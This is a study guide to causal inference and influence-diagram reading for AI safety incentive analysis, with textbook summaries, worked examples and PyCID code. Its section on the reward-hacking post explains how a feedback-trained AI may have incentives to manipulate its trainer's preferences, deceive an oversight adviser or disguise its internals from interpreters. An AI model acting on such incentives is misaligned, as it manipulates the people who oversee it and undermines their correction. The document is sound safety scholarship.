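The total slightly overstates the reading, because it counts a full page even where a section ends halfway down and includes study questions and literature notes. Readers who have never studied probability should add the 17 introductory pages. The first 24 pages in the table are enough to understand the graphical test for the value of information.

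Chapter 3 introduces direct effects, but it would be a mistake to stop at the end of it. Section 3.7 defines the controlled direct effect, the effect of changing one variable while an intervention holds the intermediate variable at a chosen value. In the recommender example, with invented numbers, switching to polarising posts has a controlled direct effect of −1 click if we keep the user calm (2 clicks instead of 3) and +1 if we keep the user agitated (6 instead of 5).

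An instrumental control incentive depends on the opinions that neutral posts would have produced. Those opinions differ between users, so holding opinion at one fixed value cannot express the incentive in general. Pearl and colleagues also warn that subtracting the direct effect from the total effect may not yield a meaningful indirect effect. They solve the problem with counterfactuals in chapter 4, where section 4.5.2 gives the definitions a reader needs.

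#### What a reader can skip at first

Most of the remaining pages cover estimating effects from data. The longest parts are sections 3.2 to 3.4 on adjustment, 3.6 on weighting and 3.8 on linear models.

Pearl and colleagues illustrate the front-door method in section 3.4 with invented data on 800,000 people, half of them smokers. In the data, 15% of the smokers and 90.25% of the non-smokers have lung cancer. An unmeasured gene may influence both smoking and cancer, so this comparison can't establish how smoking affects cancer. But if smoking causes cancer only by depositing tar in the lungs, and the gene doesn't affect tar directly, an analyst can separately estimate the effect of smoking on tar and the effect of tar on cancer.

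1. Of the smokers, 95% have tar deposits, compared with 5% of the non-smokers.
2. Among people with tar, 15% of smokers and 95% of non-smokers have cancer. Since each group is half of the population, giving everyone tar would produce a cancer rate of 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.55. Without tar, the rates are 10% and 90%, so removing tar from everyone would produce a rate of 0.50.
3. If everybody smoked, the cancer rate would be 0.95 × 0.55 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.5475. If nobody did, it would be 0.05 × 0.55 + 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.5025.

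Smoking therefore raises the risk by 4.5 percentage points in these data, although the smokers had far less cancer. An incentive analyst can postpone this kind of argument, because whether a graph admits an incentive doesn't depend on the numbers.

Estimation matters when someone has to measure an effect in a system that is already running. Suppose a company has records of 1,000 users, half of them interested in politics. Its recommender showed political posts to 90% of the interested users, 80% of whom clicked, and to 10% of the others, 20% of whom clicked. Of the 500 users who saw a political post, 370 (74%) clicked. How many would click if the company showed everyone political posts?

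In Section 3.6, Pearl and colleagues answer such questions by weighting each record by 1 divided by the probability of the treatment that the person received. The 360 clicks from interested users count 1/0.9 times each, for a total of 400, and the 10 clicks from the others count 1/0.1 times each, for a total of 100. The estimate is 500 clicks from 1,000 users, or 50%. Pearl and colleagues caution that the method works only if the variables used for the weights block every misleading path between treatment and outcome, and that otherwise weighting can make the bias worse. The analyst therefore still needs the graph to choose those variables.

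A designer who wants to compare a diagram with records of a real system should also read section 2.5, which takes about four pages to show how to test a graph using d-separation. If the graph implies that two variables are independent once a third is known, and the data show that they are not, the graph is wrong, and the failed test shows where to look for the missing path. A graph that passes every such test may still be wrong, because graphs with the same connections, and the same colliders between variables that are not directly connected, imply the same independencies, and these tests can't tell them apart. For example, they can't determine from weather records whether clouds cause rain or rain causes clouds.

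### Causality for the formal theory

Pearl's *Causality* appeared in 2000, with a second edition in 2009. The working group picks out three chapters. Chapter 1 introduces probability, graphs and causal models, chapter 3 covers when one can work out an effect from data, and chapter 7 sets out the formal theory of counterfactuals, including twin networks.

Chapters 1 and 7 are obvious choices for readers who want to follow proofs about incentives. Chapter 3 is harder to justify for this purpose because much of it deals with estimation. It does explain the do-calculus, a set of rules for turning questions about interventions into questions about data, which the Primer leaves out as too advanced. The do-calculus is valuable background for a researcher, but none of the four graphical criteria in *Agent Incentives* requires it. Chapter 10, on actual causation, may be more useful to readers interested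 in harm or intention, and chapter 4 covers direct and indirect effects, which are relevant to path-specific objectives.

### Books on decisions

*Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2009), by Daphne Koller and Nir Friedman, is the most useful textbook for the half of the theory that causal inference textbooks leave out. It has more than 1,200 pages, and Pearl and colleagues list it among the more advanced introductions to graphical models, but a student of incentives needs only a small part of it. Chapter 22 covers utilities and decisions, and Chapter 23 covers influence diagrams, including how to find an optimal policy, which observations a decision-maker can ignore, and the value of information.

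These chapters teach influence diagrams in their older form, with probability tables instead of functions, so they don't prepare a reader for the counterfactuals behind instrumental control incentives. A structural causal influence model combines the decisions and utilities of Koller and Friedman's chapter 23 with the functions and background variables of the Primer. A reader who has studied both will recognise nearly every part of its definition in *Agent Incentives*, but must still learn response incentives and instrumental control incentives from the paper. For research on causal games, the reader also needs an introduction to game theory.

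Some newer books are for people who build software. Manning's *Causal AI*, by Robert Ness, takes a code-first approach to causal machine learning. The publisher advertises it for building explainable models and predicting counterfactual outcomes, with applications including recommendation engines and self-driving cars. It could suit a programmer who finds formulas off-putting, but it treats recommenders as systems to improve, while an incentive analyst wants to know how they might affect their users. *Causal Artificial Intelligence* is a different book, by Elias Bareinboim, who co-authored the 2020 criterion for insoluble influence diagrams.

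### Potential outcomes or graphs?

Many statisticians and economists learn about causality through potential outcomes, with few graphs or none. Guido Imbens and Donald Rubin present this approach in their 2015 textbook. Each person has one potential outcome for every treatment they could receive, and the investigator sees only the outcome for the treatment that person got. In the preface to *Elements*, Peters and colleagues list this textbook and *Causality* as comprehensive treatments, and remark that researchers still debate many conceptual problems in the field, "often with considerable intensity".

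The recommender that tossed a coin between political and apolitical posts shows how the approach works. Each user has two potential outcomes, so there are four types of user: those who would click on either post, on neither, only on the political one, or only on the apolitical one. The experiment found a click rate of one half for both kinds of post. Hence

- share who click on either + share who click only on political posts = 0.5
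- share who click on either + share who click only on apolitical posts = 0.5.

These equations show that the last two types are equally common, but not how common they are. Suppose we assume that nobody who would click on an apolitical post would refuse a political one. Then there are no users of the fourth type, and none of the third, because the two types are equally common. Half of the users click on both kinds of post and half click on neither. A user who clicked on a political post would therefore have clicked on an apolitical one too, which we could not learn from the experiment alone.

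Statisticians call this kind of assumption monotonicity. It is easy to state with potential outcomes, but neither the presence nor the absence of an arrow in a graph can express it. Supporters of potential outcomes regard this as a serious weakness of graphs. They also argue that investigators who have run an experiment, or found a natural one, know how people came to receive the treatment but little else, so drawing a complete graph would commit them to many claims about missing arrows that they can't defend and don't need.

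Pearl's side replies that analysts don't have to choose between potential outcomes and structural causal models, because potential outcomes are counterfactuals, and a structural causal model determines all of them. An analyst can add monotonicity as a condition on the model's functions. Pearl and colleagues do this in section 4.5.1 of the Primer, where they calculate the probability that a treatment was necessary for an outcome.

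They also have a strong argument about studies without an experiment. In these studies, supporters of potential outcomes usually have to assume that treatment is independent of the potential outcomes among people who are alike in certain respects, which is hard to judge directly. Suppose weight affects both whether patients take a drug and whether they recover. Income affects weight and drug use, while family history affects weight and recovery. Should we compare patients of the same weight?

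Many people would say yes, but that isn't enough.

This graph has the same structure as one in the Primer. Weight is a collider between income and family history, so comparing patients of equal weight opens the path drug ← income → weight ← family history → recovery. We have to adjust for weight together with either income or family history. We can work this out by following the arrows in the graph, but there is no obvious way to discover it from the independence assumption alone.

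Graphs and potential outcomes each have advantages for estimating effects, but incentive analysis depends on graphs, because every graphical criterion takes one as its input. It also uses the notation of potential outcomes. D_x, the decision an agent would have made if X had been x, is a potential outcome, and U_{X_d} is one potential outcome nested inside another. Someone trained in potential outcomes will find the definitions in *Agent Incentives* fairly familiar and will mostly need to learn d-separation.

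*Causal Inference: What If* (Hernán and Robins, 2020), usually known by its subtitle, uses both potential outcomes and graphs. It is for anyone interested in causal inference, from epidemiologists to computer scientists. Its three parts increase in difficulty and cover causal inference without models, with models, and from complex longitudinal data. "Models" here means statistical models, which make up for missing data by assuming a certain shape for the relationship between variables, so the part "without models" still includes causal graphs.

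The third part, on treatments that doctors repeat or change over time, is the most relevant to agents. It includes strategies that depend on how the patient has responded so far. Such a strategy has the same form as an agent's policy for a series of decisions, although the aim is still to estimate its effect from data. The book and its data sets are free to download, and a printed edition is due at the end of October 2026. Hernán and Robins may revise the online text without recording the changes, so a page citation needs the date of the copy used.

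## How courses, tutorials and exercises connect the two

The causality textbooks teach causal models without decisions, and the incentive papers assume that the reader can already combine causal models with decisions. The Causal Incentives Working Group has produced a conference tutorial, a sequence of five blog posts and a Python library that help with the step in between. The tutorial and the posts explain the main ideas well but contain almost no exercises. The library lets a reader check graphs and policies, but its 2021 version can't compute the nested counterfactuals behind instrumental control incentives. AI safety courses add little. Of two complete syllabi, one includes an optional 15-minute reading on influence diagrams and the other doesn't mention them.

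### A tutorial with four slides on causality

*Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023) is a set of slides for a tutorial at UAI, a conference on uncertainty in artificial intelligence. Fox and Everitt present the tutorial in a recording that lasts 1 hour and 36 minutes. The slides begin with causality, then cover fairness, manipulation and human control. After a break, they cover what makes something an agent, games with several agents, and how agents cope with unfamiliar environments.

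Only four slides explain causality. The first defines A as a cause of B if an outside intervention that changes A would also change B. The second shows the sprinkler graph with a probability table for each variable. The third and fourth turn the sprinkler into a decision and its probability table into the agent's policy. Anyone who already knows graphical models can follow this, and many people at such a conference presumably know them. A newcomer would have trouble soon afterwards, because the slides on fairness use counterfactual notation and then the d-separation test for useful observations, but no slide shows how to compute a counterfactual or check whether a path is open.

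The fairness example itself is a good introduction to response incentives. A system reads job applications and predicts how a human assessor would rate each candidate. Gender affects which degree a candidate has, and the system sees the degree. Suppose that 60% of the men and 30% of the women have an engineering degree, and that the system recommends exactly those candidates. Carey and colleagues distinguish three standards of fairness:

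- Demographic parity requires the average prediction to be the same for men and women. The system fails, because it recommends 60% of one group and 30% of the other.
- Counterfactual fairness requires that each candidate would have received the same prediction if their gender had been different. The system fails if some woman without the degree would have studied engineering as a man.
- Path-specific fairness first asks which causal paths are acceptable. If we decide that gender may affect the prediction through the choice of degree, the system passes, because there is no other path.

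An auditor could apply any of these standards to a finished model. Carey and colleagues then ask how to audit a training procedure before it has produced a model. They call unfairness "incentivised" if every optimal predictor is unfair. With counterfactual fairness as the standard, this is the same as a response incentive on gender. The definition is easier to remember as the answer to a practical question than as one of four similar definitions in a paper.

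#### A proof to try

The slides on human control contain a result that would make a good exercise, because they give the conditions and the conclusion but not the proof. A person sees some information, pa^H, and gives a command H, where H = 0 means "shut down". S = 0 means that the system does shut down, and U is the person's utility. The conditions are:

- Obedience: S_{H=0} = 0. If the person commands a shutdown, the system shuts down.
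- Vigilance: if E[U | pa^H] < E[U_{S=0} | pa^H], then H = 0. The person commands a shutdown whenever they can expect to be better off with the system off.
- Caution: E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0. Shutting the system down does no harm on average.

Together these imply that E[U] ≥ 0, so the system does no harm on average either. To prove it, suppose that in some situation the person expects less utility from the system than from a shutdown. A vigilant person then commands a shutdown, and an obedient system carries it out. But then U and U_{S=0} are equal, which contradicts the assumption. So no such situation exists, and averaging over all situations gives E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0.

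The proof uses no probability beyond averages, but it relies on what statisticians call consistency: U equals U_{S=0} whenever S is actually 0. Someone who has worked through the Primer's chapter on counterfactuals should find the argument within a few minutes. The tutorial's four slides on causality probably aren't enough preparation for that.

#### What the later slides assume

The only task in the slides is to consider, during a 15-minute break, what an agent is. The second half relies on causal discovery and game theory. In one example, an agent learns to play a game in which a coin gives the reward. The coin is always in the same place during training, and the agent fails when somebody moves it.

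Carey and colleagues explain the failure using faithfulness, an assumption from causal discovery that two variables are statistically independent only when the graph requires it. The coin's position causes the reward, but the position never varies in training, so the two can't be correlated. Faithfulness fails, and the agent can't learn from its training data that the position matters. Readers of *Elements* will recognise the argument, but the slides cover it in a few lines, which is too fast for anyone else.

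### Five blog posts

The working group's sequence of posts, *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, builds on the tutorial and goes more slowly. In the first post, Everitt, Hammond and colleagues promise to explain their jargon for researchers from different backgrounds. The second post requires only a basic knowledge of conditional probability.

| Post | What it teaches | What the reader must learn elsewhere |
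|---|---|---|
| 1. Introduction | Why ideas such as intention, harm and fairness involve causality | All the formal theory |
| 2. Causality | Interventions, counterfactuals, influence diagrams and causal games | d-separation |
| 3. Agency | Mechanism nodes, and ways in which agents differ | How to discover a graph by experiment |
| 4. Incentives | The four incentive concepts, with their graphical criteria in words | Formal definitions and proofs |
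| 5. Reward hacking | How to apply the criteria to human feedback | Incentives with several agents |

None of the posts sets exercises, although the third ends with open research questions.

The most useful part of the second post, *Causality: A Brief Introduction*, may be its classification of models. Hammond and colleagues distinguish nine kinds by how many agents a model contains and which questions it can be used to answer.

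| | Association | Intervention | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | Joint probability distribution | Causal Bayesian network | Structural causal model |
| One agent | Influence diagram | Causal influence diagram | Structural causal influence model |
| Several agents | Multi-agent influence diagram | Causal game | Structural causal game |

A causal Bayesian network is a causal graph with a probability table for each variable. The Primer teaches the material in the top row, so most of what its readers still have to learn is in the rows below.

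The sprinkler example changes halfway through the post, which could confuse a careful reader. The first version has no rain. The sprinkler is on 30% of the time, and the grass is always green when the sprinkler is on and green 30% of the time when it is off. In the second version, the garden with the timer, the sprinkler is on 70% of the time.

Comparing the two versions is a good exercise. In the first, nothing influences both the sprinkler and the grass, so the probability of green grass is 0.3 whether we see that the sprinkler is off or switch it off by hand. With the timer, the probability is 1 if we see that the sprinkler is off and 0.3 if we switch it off. Seeing and doing also differ in the first version if we start from the grass. Painting the grass green leaves the probability that the sprinkler is on at 0.3. Seeing green grass raises it to 0.3/0.51, or about 0.59, because the grass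 is green with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51.

In the third post, *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues use the sprinkler example to introduce mechanism nodes, then list eight ways in which one agent can be more of an agent than another. These include how many options it has, how much it influences, how quickly it adapts and how coherently it pursues a goal. On their account, the Go-playing program AlphaGo is more coherent than a person but has far fewer options. The post is less of a lesson than the earlier ones, because the list is a programme for research that a student can't yet do much with.

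#### One sentence on d-separation

In the fourth post, Everitt and colleagues give a one-sentence test for the value of information: an observation may be valuable if a path can carry information from it to the utility, given the decision and everything the agent observes. For example, a gardener sees a weather forecast and notices whether the newspaper has arrived. The forecast may be valuable because the path forecast ← weather → grass carries information, but the newspaper's arrival has no such path.

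This is correct provided that only variables in the middle of a path are counted as blocking it. If it is read as a claim about independence, it has the same fault as Nielsen and Jensen's criterion, because the forecast is one of the things the gardener observes. *Agent Incentives* is a better source for readers who want to learn the test and use it.

#### Adding a second adviser

The fifth post, *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective* (Ward, Everitt and colleagues, 2023), is the best one to work through on paper. It considers an AI system that a person trains by rewarding its behaviour. The person has to see the behaviour to judge it, and seeing it may change what the person wants. In the diagram, arrows run from the behaviour to the person's preferences and from the preferences to the feedback, which is the system's utility. The preferences lie on a directed path from the decision to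 the utility, so the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on them.

One proposed remedy is scalable oversight, in which a second AI system advises the person, for example by pointing out errors in a summary that looks convincing. We draw this by adding a node for the advice, with an arrow from the behaviour to the advice and another from the advice to the feedback. The path through the person's preferences is still there, so the incentive to manipulate the person remains. The new path through the advice means the system may also have a reason to deceive the adviser. The adviser could still make manipulation harder in practice, which the graph doesn't show.

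Ward and colleagues then examine interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network. The advice now depends on the network's internal workings, and whether the system has an incentive to disguise them depends on which node is the decision. They settle this by asking what retraining would change. If the person rewarded different behaviour, training would produce different internal workings, but the way those workings lead to behaviour would stay the same. The internal workings are therefore the decision, and the graph admits an incentive to fool whoever interprets them.

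The same post explains how a path-specific objective differs from an impact measure, which penalises a system for changing something. Suppose a recommender shows a chess article to a user who would never have taken up chess under a safe default policy. An impact measure on the user's preferences penalises the recommender for the new interest, so the recommender may try to keep the user away from chess. A path-specific objective ignores the change, so the recommender has no reason to encourage or prevent the interest. However, a path-specific objective does nothing to stop a user from drifting into an echo chamber.

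Ward and colleagues announced a further post on why agents with a correct reward may still learn the wrong goal. When a reader later asked about it, Everitt said it was delayed and that most of its content would come from *Robust agents learn causal world models*. The sequence's contents page lists five posts. A reader who wants the material on generalisation has to use the tutorial's slides or the paper.

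### The sprinkler problem in PyCID

PyCID is a free Python library for building and analysing influence diagrams. You can install it with `python3 -m pip install pycid`. The code below follows version 0.2.6, which Fox, Everitt and colleagues (2021) describe in *PyCID*, and may need small changes to work with later releases.

In the example of the gardener who sees the rain, R stands for rain, S for the sprinkler, G for green grass and U for utility. PyCID takes the graph as a list of arrows, followed by the names of the decision and the utility, and treats every other node as ordinary.

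```python
import pycid

cid = pycid.CID(
    [("R", "S"), ("R", "G"), ("S", "G"), ("S", "U"), ("G", "U")],
    decisions=["S"],
    utilities=["U"],
)
cid.draw()
```

The last line draws the diagram, which is the easiest way to notice a missing or reversed arrow. The next step adds the numbers.

```python
cid.add_cpds(
    R=pycid.bernoulli(0.3),
    S=[0, 1],
    G=lambda r, s: int(r == 1 or s == 1),
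    U=lambda s, g: 10 * g - 2 * s,
)
```

The functions are the same as before, with each parent's name in lower case. For the sprinkler, we list only the options. Python then finds the policy:

```python
solution = cid.solve()
cid.add_cpds(solution["S"])
cid.expected_utility({})
```

The solution should be to run the sprinkler when R is 0 and leave it off when R is 1, with an expected utility of 8.6. Once the solution is in the model, we can also calculate the expected utility under an intervention. For example, `cid.expected_utility({}, intervention={"S": 0})` gives 3, the expected utility if somebody disables the sprinkler.

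Interventions also make it easy to reproduce the story of the neighbour who paints the grass green every night. Setting G to 1 by intervention gives 8.6, the result for a gardener who doesn't know about the paint. For a gardener who does know, we replace the function for G with the constant 1, give S its two options again and re-solve the model, which gives 10. A beginner who has done this once is unlikely to confuse interventions made before the policy is chosen with those made after.

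#### Asking about incentives

Four functions apply the graphical criteria. They use only the graph, so they work even if the reader skips the step that adds numbers.

```python
pycid.admits_voi_list(cid, "S")   # value of information
pycid.admits_ri_list(cid, "S")    # response incentive
pycid.admits_voc_list(cid)        # value of control
pycid.admits_ici_list(cid, "S")   # instrumental control incentive
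```

A useful exercise is to add a barometer, with an arrow from rain, and use the criteria to predict how the answers depend on what the gardener sees.

| Gardener sees | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Rain | Rain | Rain, grass, utility | Sprinkler, grass, utility |
| Rain and barometer | Rain | Rain | Rain, grass, utility | Sprinkler, grass, utility |
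| Barometer | Rain, barometer | Rain, barometer | Rain, barometer, grass, utility | Sprinkler, grass, utility |

The last column includes the sprinkler and the utility because they are the two ends of the path. Fox and colleagues' list for the recommender similarly contains the posts, the user's later opinions and the clicks. Only the opinions are informative, since an agent trivially has reason to control its own decision (the posts) and its own utility (the clicks).

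A separate function calculates the value of information from the numbers. It should reproduce the earlier figures of 0.6 for rain, and about 0.29 for the barometer if the gardener can't see the rain.

To make the system fairer in the library's version of the grade prediction example, Fox and colleagues delete the link from the school to the prediction, after which no variable admits a response incentive. But the only remaining observation is gender, which has no bearing on the grade. The predictor can therefore do no better than predicting the same grade for every applicant, and the university would have no reason to use it.

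The value of information query lists race only after the deletion. *Agent Incentives* warns that hiding information carries this risk.

#### Games and threats

PyCID also finds Nash equilibria, which makes it an easy introduction to causal games. In one of its examples, two taxis choose between an expensive hotel and a cheap one, and the second taxi sees where the first has stopped. Each cell in the payoff table gives the first taxi's payoff and then the second's.

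| | Second taxi at expensive hotel | Second taxi at cheap hotel |
|---|---|---|
| First taxi at expensive hotel | 2, 2 | 5, 3 |
| First taxi at cheap hotel | 3, 5 | 1, 1 |

PyCID lists three equilibria without randomisation. In one of them, the second taxi goes to the expensive hotel whatever the first does. The first taxi then prefers the cheap hotel, where it gets 3 instead of 2. This equilibrium depends on a threat that the second taxi would never carry out. If the first taxi did stop at the expensive hotel, the second would get 3 by going to the cheap one and only 2 by following.

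In another equilibrium, the second taxi goes to the cheap hotel whatever happens, which would be a mistake if the first taxi were already there. When asked for subgame perfect equilibria, in which each decision has to be the best one even in situations that never arise, PyCID returns only the third equilibrium, where the first taxi takes the expensive hotel and the second always goes to whichever hotel is free.

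#### Nested counterfactuals by hand

In 2021 PyCID did not support structural causal models, so it could check whether a graph admits an instrumental control incentive but couldn't calculate the nested counterfactual that defines one. Fox and colleagues listed support for these models among their future plans, along with incentives for several decisions and several agents.

For small examples, ordinary Python is enough. Two functions describe the garden on a given day:

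```python
def grass(rain, sprinkler):
    return int(rain or sprinkler)

def utility(green, sprinkler):
    return 10 * green - 2 * sprinkler

utility(grass(0, 1), 1)   # 8, what happens on a dry day
utility(grass(0, 0), 0)   # 0, if the sprinkler had been off
utility(grass(0, 0), 1)   # -2, the nested counterfactual
```

The last line uses two different values for the sprinkler, as in the test that splits a decision in two. Writing it as code makes it easy to distinguish from the line above. The recommender works the same way, with one function from posts to opinions and another from posts and opinions to clicks.

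PyCID can also generate random diagrams of a chosen size, which suits independent study. Students can make up as many practice questions as they like, answer them by following paths and compare their answers with the library's. Fox and colleagues suggest using random diagrams to look for counterexamples to conjectures, and a student might discover in the same way that a half-remembered rule is wrong.

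The PyCID paper, the tutorial's slides and the posts report no trials with students, so whether any of this helps people learn is a matter of judgement.

### What AI safety courses assign

Many people enter AI safety through reading groups, so it matters whether these groups cover influence diagrams. Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*, a widely used syllabus designed for discussion in groups of four to six people, introduced them in the seventh of its eight weeks. The archived version, which predates the February 2023 round, called for some fluency in basic statistics and mathematical notation but no background in machine learning.

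In week 7, participants had to read one of three short pieces on agent foundations, which is research on theories of agents in the real world. One option was *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, which was estimated to take 15 minutes. The week's core reading came to nearly two hours. The Primer was further reading, with a note that Pearl's approach underlies a wide range of work on agent foundations. The earlier weeks didn't cover causal graphs, and none of week 7's exercises was about them.

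Another of the three choices was a talk on finite factored sets, Scott Garrabrant's attempt to improve on Pearl's framework. The assigned excerpts take about ten minutes and include a summary of Pearl's approach. A participant could therefore encounter a proposed successor to Pearl's theory after spending only a few minutes on Pearl's own.

The *Technical AI Safety Reading List*, adapted from an earlier syllabus of the same course, also lasts eight weeks. It contains no required or optional reading on causal models or influence diagrams. Its week on "other paradigms" covers agents embedded in their environment, interpretability and open-ended AI. These syllabi show that someone can finish a serious introduction to AI safety without seeing an influence diagram, but two related syllabi are too few to support a claim about the whole field.

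Ngo's notes suggest one reason. He describes agent foundations as less closely connected to existing systems than the course's other approaches, and says people disagree about its relevance to deep learning. Newer courses spend much of their time on trained models. *Technical AI Safety* (2025), a participant's summary of a six-week course by the training organisation BlueDot Impact, lists evaluations, deception by models, and methods for training safer models among the course's topics. Another participant singles out the unit on mechanistic interpretability. For background, BlueDot Impact recommends a two-hour introduction to AI, which wouldn't prepare participants for counterfactuals.

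Student groups work under similar limits. MAIA, the AI alignment group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, runs an eight-week reading group whose summer 2026 curriculum assigns no work outside the weekly meetings. The rule is sensible for attracting beginners, but d-separation takes practice. A short exercise would fit well in the unit on outer alignment, which deals with misspecified rewards. Participants who understand only directed paths could draw the diagram of a system that a person trains by feedback, find the path through the person's preferences and then try to remove it.

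### Courses on causality as preparation

General courses on causality start from causal inference rather than agent incentives, and like the textbooks they mostly stop before covering decisions. *Causality and Graphical Models* (Williams, 2024) covers the subject in 24 slides for a machine learning course at the University of Edinburgh. Williams's outline lists structural causal models, interventions, confounding, adjustment and counterfactuals, and he refers students who want more to a separate course. The slides would be adequate preparation for the working group's second post, and would suit it better than a full course on estimation.

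Lecture notes from Oxford's statistics department (2025) are more ambitious, and are meant to prepare students to read advanced papers on causality. They cover sources of bias, causal discovery and several estimation methods. These methods prepare students for papers that mostly concern effects in data, so someone who wants to read *Agent Incentives* would spend a large part of the course on skills that the paper doesn't use.

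Jonas Peters, who co-wrote *Elements*, and Niklas Pfister have written notebooks to accompany the book. Peters describes them as self-contained, with several coding exercises. They suit a reader who learns by programming and could come before PyCID, since they give practice with causal models and data, to which PyCID adds decisions and utilities.
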